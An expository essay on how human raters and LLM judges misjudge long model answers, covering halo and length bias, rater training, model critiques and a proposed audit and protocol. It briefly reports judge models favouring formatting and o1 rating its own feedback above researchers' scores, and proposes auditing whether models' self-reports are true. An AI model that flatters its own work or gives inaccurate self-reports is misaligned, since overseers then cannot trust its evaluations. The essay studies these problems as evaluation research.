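When raters give only an overall verdict, nobody specifies how much each quality should count. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) estimated how much each of nine qualities counted in a sample of 5,074 human choices between long answers. Coherence and completeness counted most, while factuality had only a moderate influence. Programs scored the qualities, and errors in their factuality scores would make factuality look less important than it was.

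The obvious remedy is to ask for separate scores. Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and GPT-4 compare the same twelve kinds of answer separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The next table shows how many Elo points a correct 100-word answer lost when they halved its length, and how many it lost when they kept the length but filled it with major errors.

| Judge | Overall verdict: half the length | Overall verdict: major errors | Accuracy score: half the length | Accuracy score: major errors |
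|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 121 | 66 | 93 | 26 |
| Experts | 133 | 270 | 140 | 217 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 621 | 42 | 406 |

The short answers contained no errors, so halving the length should have barely lowered their accuracy ratings. GPT-4's penalty for short answers fell from 386 points to 42. The crowd's penalty was still 93 points, more than three times its penalty for major errors. Wu and Aji report no significant improvement in the crowd's ratings and advise against relying on crowdworkers. The experts' penalty for short answers didn't fall either, though that estimate is based on few comparisons.

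The comparison somewhat favoured GPT-4, which judged each quality in a separate query, while the human raters gave all three verdicts on the same page. When the researchers put all three questions to GPT-4 in one prompt, its penalty for a short answer rose from 42 points to 138. It then rated the short correct answer as less accurate than a long one with a minor factual error. Wu and Aji suggest that judgements made together can influence one another. The crowd's failure therefore shows that asking three questions on one page doesn't help much, but we can't tell from it what would happen if each person judged only accuracy.

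Because of the halo effect, separate scales probably won't produce independent scores when one rater fills them all in. Even with a separate scale for language, the rater's overall impression can affect the accuracy score, and the rater may not notice this influence, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students didn't.

Raters may also interpret individual criteria differently while sharing an overall impression. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of students' written answers, human raters often agreed more on the overall score than on individual criteria. A shared halo effect could explain this, as could criteria that were hard to tell apart.

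### Separate raters and plain claims

When different people rate accuracy and style, as in the research on job ratings, one rater's personal impression can't affect both scores. But if the accuracy raters still read the polished answer, a good impression that all readers share will raise their scores too.

A researcher could therefore give the accuracy raters only the list of claims and the sources, with each claim in neutral wording. "The starting dose is undoubtedly 500 mg" and "I think the starting dose is 500 mg" would both become "The starting dose is 500 mg". Other raters could judge from the full answer whether its confidence was appropriate.

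Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, four of them false, and raters accept all the true ones. If raters who see only a list of the claims accept 30% of the false ones, the answer scores (16 + 1.2) / 20, or 86%, compared with a true figure of 80%. If they accept 60% because they are reading the claims in a confident, fluent answer, it scores 92%. Splitting the answer into claims wouldn't remove those six extra points if raters still had the full answer in front of them. The acceptance rates are invented because nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements, but the experiment would be easy to run.

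Using two groups of raters for each answer and having someone rewrite its claims would cost more. The rewriting can also introduce mistakes, and it removes context that a careful rater might have used to catch a contradiction.

Randomizing the order of answers is far easier. Wu and Aji's experts chose the second answer in 44.5% of comparisons and the first in 35.5%, but that difference (89 verdicts against 71) could easily be chance. The crowd raters split almost evenly, choosing the first in 45.9% and the second in 44.8%. Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling both the order of the tasks and the position of each model's answer. A rater may still favour one position, but shuffling keeps that habit from favouring one model. It doesn't reduce biases related to length, detail or tone, because these stay the same wherever the answer appears.

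### Training and expertise

Frame-of-reference training gives raters a common standard before they start. A trainer defines each quality, shows examples of good and bad performance, has raters score practice cases, and explains where their scores differ from the experts'. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review of rater training, and a 2012 update by Roch and colleagues, found that the training makes ratings of job performance more accurate on average.

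Simply warning raters about the halo effect is riskier. They can comply by spreading out their marks, which lowers the correlation between qualities even when the qualities really are related. The ratings then look less biased but are no more accurate.

For model answers, the practice cases should include a well-written answer that is wrong and a clumsy one that is right. In a related procedure, Fan and colleagues let raters start only after they had matched 90% of the verdicts on 35 practice records, but they didn't measure the effect of this requirement. Such a test can also teach raters the researchers' mistakes. If the answer key misses a false claim, the trained raters will agree more closely but miss it too.

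Using expert raters can also improve accuracy. Wu and Aji's experts penalised major errors far more heavily than the crowd did. They weren't necessarily specialists in the questions' subjects, so the difference may be due more to care than to knowledge. But experts are expensive, and these experts also penalised short correct answers. It makes sense to give them the same safeguards as other raters and to save their time for claims that ordinary raters can't settle.

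### Help from another model

A critique written by a model gives reasons to doubt an answer, unlike an ordinary explanation, which supports it, and can direct a rater to a suspicious line. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

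Research on teaching shows the same mixture of correct and incorrect criticism. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which 28 of 30 explanations by GPT-3.5 identified at least one real bug in a student's program, but 15 contained at least one incorrect statement. In another study it reviews, two early models caught nearly all the errors in concurrent programs, but at most 44% of their warnings were correct. These models are several years old and current ones are much better at programming, but a rater who trusts any critic can still mark down a correct answer because of a false alarm.

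The timing of the critique probably matters. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had both Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation did worse on the claims ChatGPT got wrong than people who had only the passages. To limit this effect, raters could record a verdict before they see the critique and then note any change. Comparing the two verdicts would also show how often the critic corrects raters and how often it misleads them.

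Critics and automated judges are also biased. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headers and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. Three models also favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

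Soumik then combined a rubric with step-by-step analysis and ran each comparison in both orders, recording a tie when the two verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71%. Newer models have replaced both. Also, because the test measured agreement with human preference, a judge that favors detail as people do would score higher for doing so.

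Automated judges can be overconfident about close cases. When people had called a comparison a tie, the best model that Fan and colleagues tested also rated it a tie only 9% of the time in English and 15% in Chinese. Models may also overrate their own work. Chen, Haldar and colleagues had three researchers and OpenAI's o1 score feedback on 90 student answers, and o1 scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did. Using a judge from a different developer may help, but that judge could still have the same bias toward bullet points.

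### An audit that crosses accuracy with detail

Researchers can find out how biased a particular group of raters is by giving them answers in which accuracy and detail vary independently. Wu and Aji's twelve versions did this for errors and length. The simplest audit of narrative detail needs four versions of each answer. Suppose that raters score them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, with these illustrative averages:

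| | Sparse | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Wrong | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Detail adds 0.9 points to an accurate answer and 1.0 to a wrong one, or 0.95 on average. Accuracy adds 0.6 points to a sparse answer and 0.5 to a detailed one, or 0.55 on average. These raters respond to errors, but detail raises their scores 1.7 times as much as accuracy does, and they rate a detailed wrong answer 0.4 points higher than a sparse accurate one.

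Accuracy raises ratings nearly as much in detailed answers as in sparse ones, so detail mostly adds a bonus to every answer's rating, whether or not the answer is accurate. If accuracy had raised ratings by 0.6 points in sparse answers and not at all in detailed ones, the detail would have been hiding errors. Better sources might keep detail from hiding errors but leave much of the bonus in place.

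The raters must score accuracy rather than overall quality. If they were asked which answer is better, part of the 0.95 would be deserved, because extra information can make an answer more useful.

The detail added to matched answers must not help raters find the error. For a question about when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened, the accurate sparse answer is 1890 and the wrong one could be 1910. Both detailed versions add the same true facts that don't give away the date, for example that John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the bridge and that it carries two railway tracks.

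A third pair of answers can separate the effect of detail from that of length. These answers add about as many words as the detailed versions but no specifics. For example, they might say that many people admire the bridge. If their ratings rise as much as those of the detailed versions, the raters have a length bias. A further version with invented engineers would show whether raters score true details higher than false ones. Because planted errors are often easier to find than real ones, some of the wrong answers should use mistakes that a model made.

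Each rater should see only one version of each answer, since comparing versions could reveal the purpose of the study. With 40 questions and 40 raters, each rater can score ten answers of each of the four kinds, for 400 ratings per kind. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, rating noise gives the estimated value of detail a standard error of √(1/800 + 1/800), or 0.05. The effect of detail will also vary between questions. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, it contributes a standard error of 0.5 / √40, or 0.08, which brings the combined standard error to about 0.09. Beyond this point, adding questions reduces the error more than adding raters.

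The audit is most useful for comparing rating procedures. If showing raters plain claims and sources reduces the effect of detail on ratings from 0.95 to 0.3 and raises the effect of accuracy from 0.55 to 1.4, the new procedure is clearly better. If both effects halve, raters may just be using less of the scale.

### Auditing self-reports

The same design works for a model's statements about itself when researchers know whether those statements are true. They can run a model 100 times on each of many problems and pick some that it nearly always solves and others that it usually fails. A sparse report would be "I usually get this right." A detailed one could add that the model identifies the type of problem, works through the steps and checks the result.

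A model's self-report can be true or false with exactly the same wording. Researchers can attach it to a problem the model solves or to a similar-looking one it fails. Raters who see only the report can't tell which is the case, so its accuracy shouldn't affect their ratings, and any preference they show for detail is unjustified. A second group could also see the results of ten of the model's runs. If those raters still score detailed false reports above sparse true ones, a lack of evidence doesn't explain their preference.

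For reports about internal states, researchers can use concept injection to make a claim such as "I notice a thought about bread" true in some trials and false in others. Any added detail, such as a description of the thought as warm or insistent, needs its own label because the injection may neither confirm nor refute it. For reports of feelings, where nobody knows the truth, an audit can measure the effect of detail on ratings but not how well raters recognise accuracy.

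### A protocol

In the list below, "tested" means that someone has measured the step's effect, or the problem it addresses, with people judging model outputs. "Borrowed" means that the main evidence comes from another field, and "untested" means that only arguments support the step so far.

1. Write down what the rating should measure, then write a rubric for each question with examples of unclear cases. Borrowed from job interviews.
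2. Collect several answers to each prompt, remove the models' names and randomise the order. Tested for order, where the effects on people were small.
3. Split each answer into claims, keep their conditions, and have a person compare the list with the original. Tested, with large gains in agreement and less evidence on accuracy.
4. Train raters on scored examples that include polished wrong answers and clumsy correct ones. Borrowed from job ratings.
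5. Give the accuracy raters the claims in plain wording, the full sources, enough time to search them and the option to say "can't tell". The sources are borrowed from fact-checking, and the plain wording is untested.
6. Have different people judge clarity and helpfulness from the full answer. Borrowed from research on job ratings.
7. Have another reader check the full answer for omissions, misleading order and unjustified confidence. Untested.
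8. Show a model's critique only after the rater has recorded a first verdict, and send unresolved claims to a specialist. Critiques are tested on code, but this order is untested.
9. Combine the scores by a rule fixed in advance, and report the number and seriousness of false claims next to the average. Borrowed from job interviews.
10. Mix audit answers into the ordinary work, and publish what detail and accuracy were worth to these raters. Untested for narrative detail, though Wu and Aji tested a version with length.
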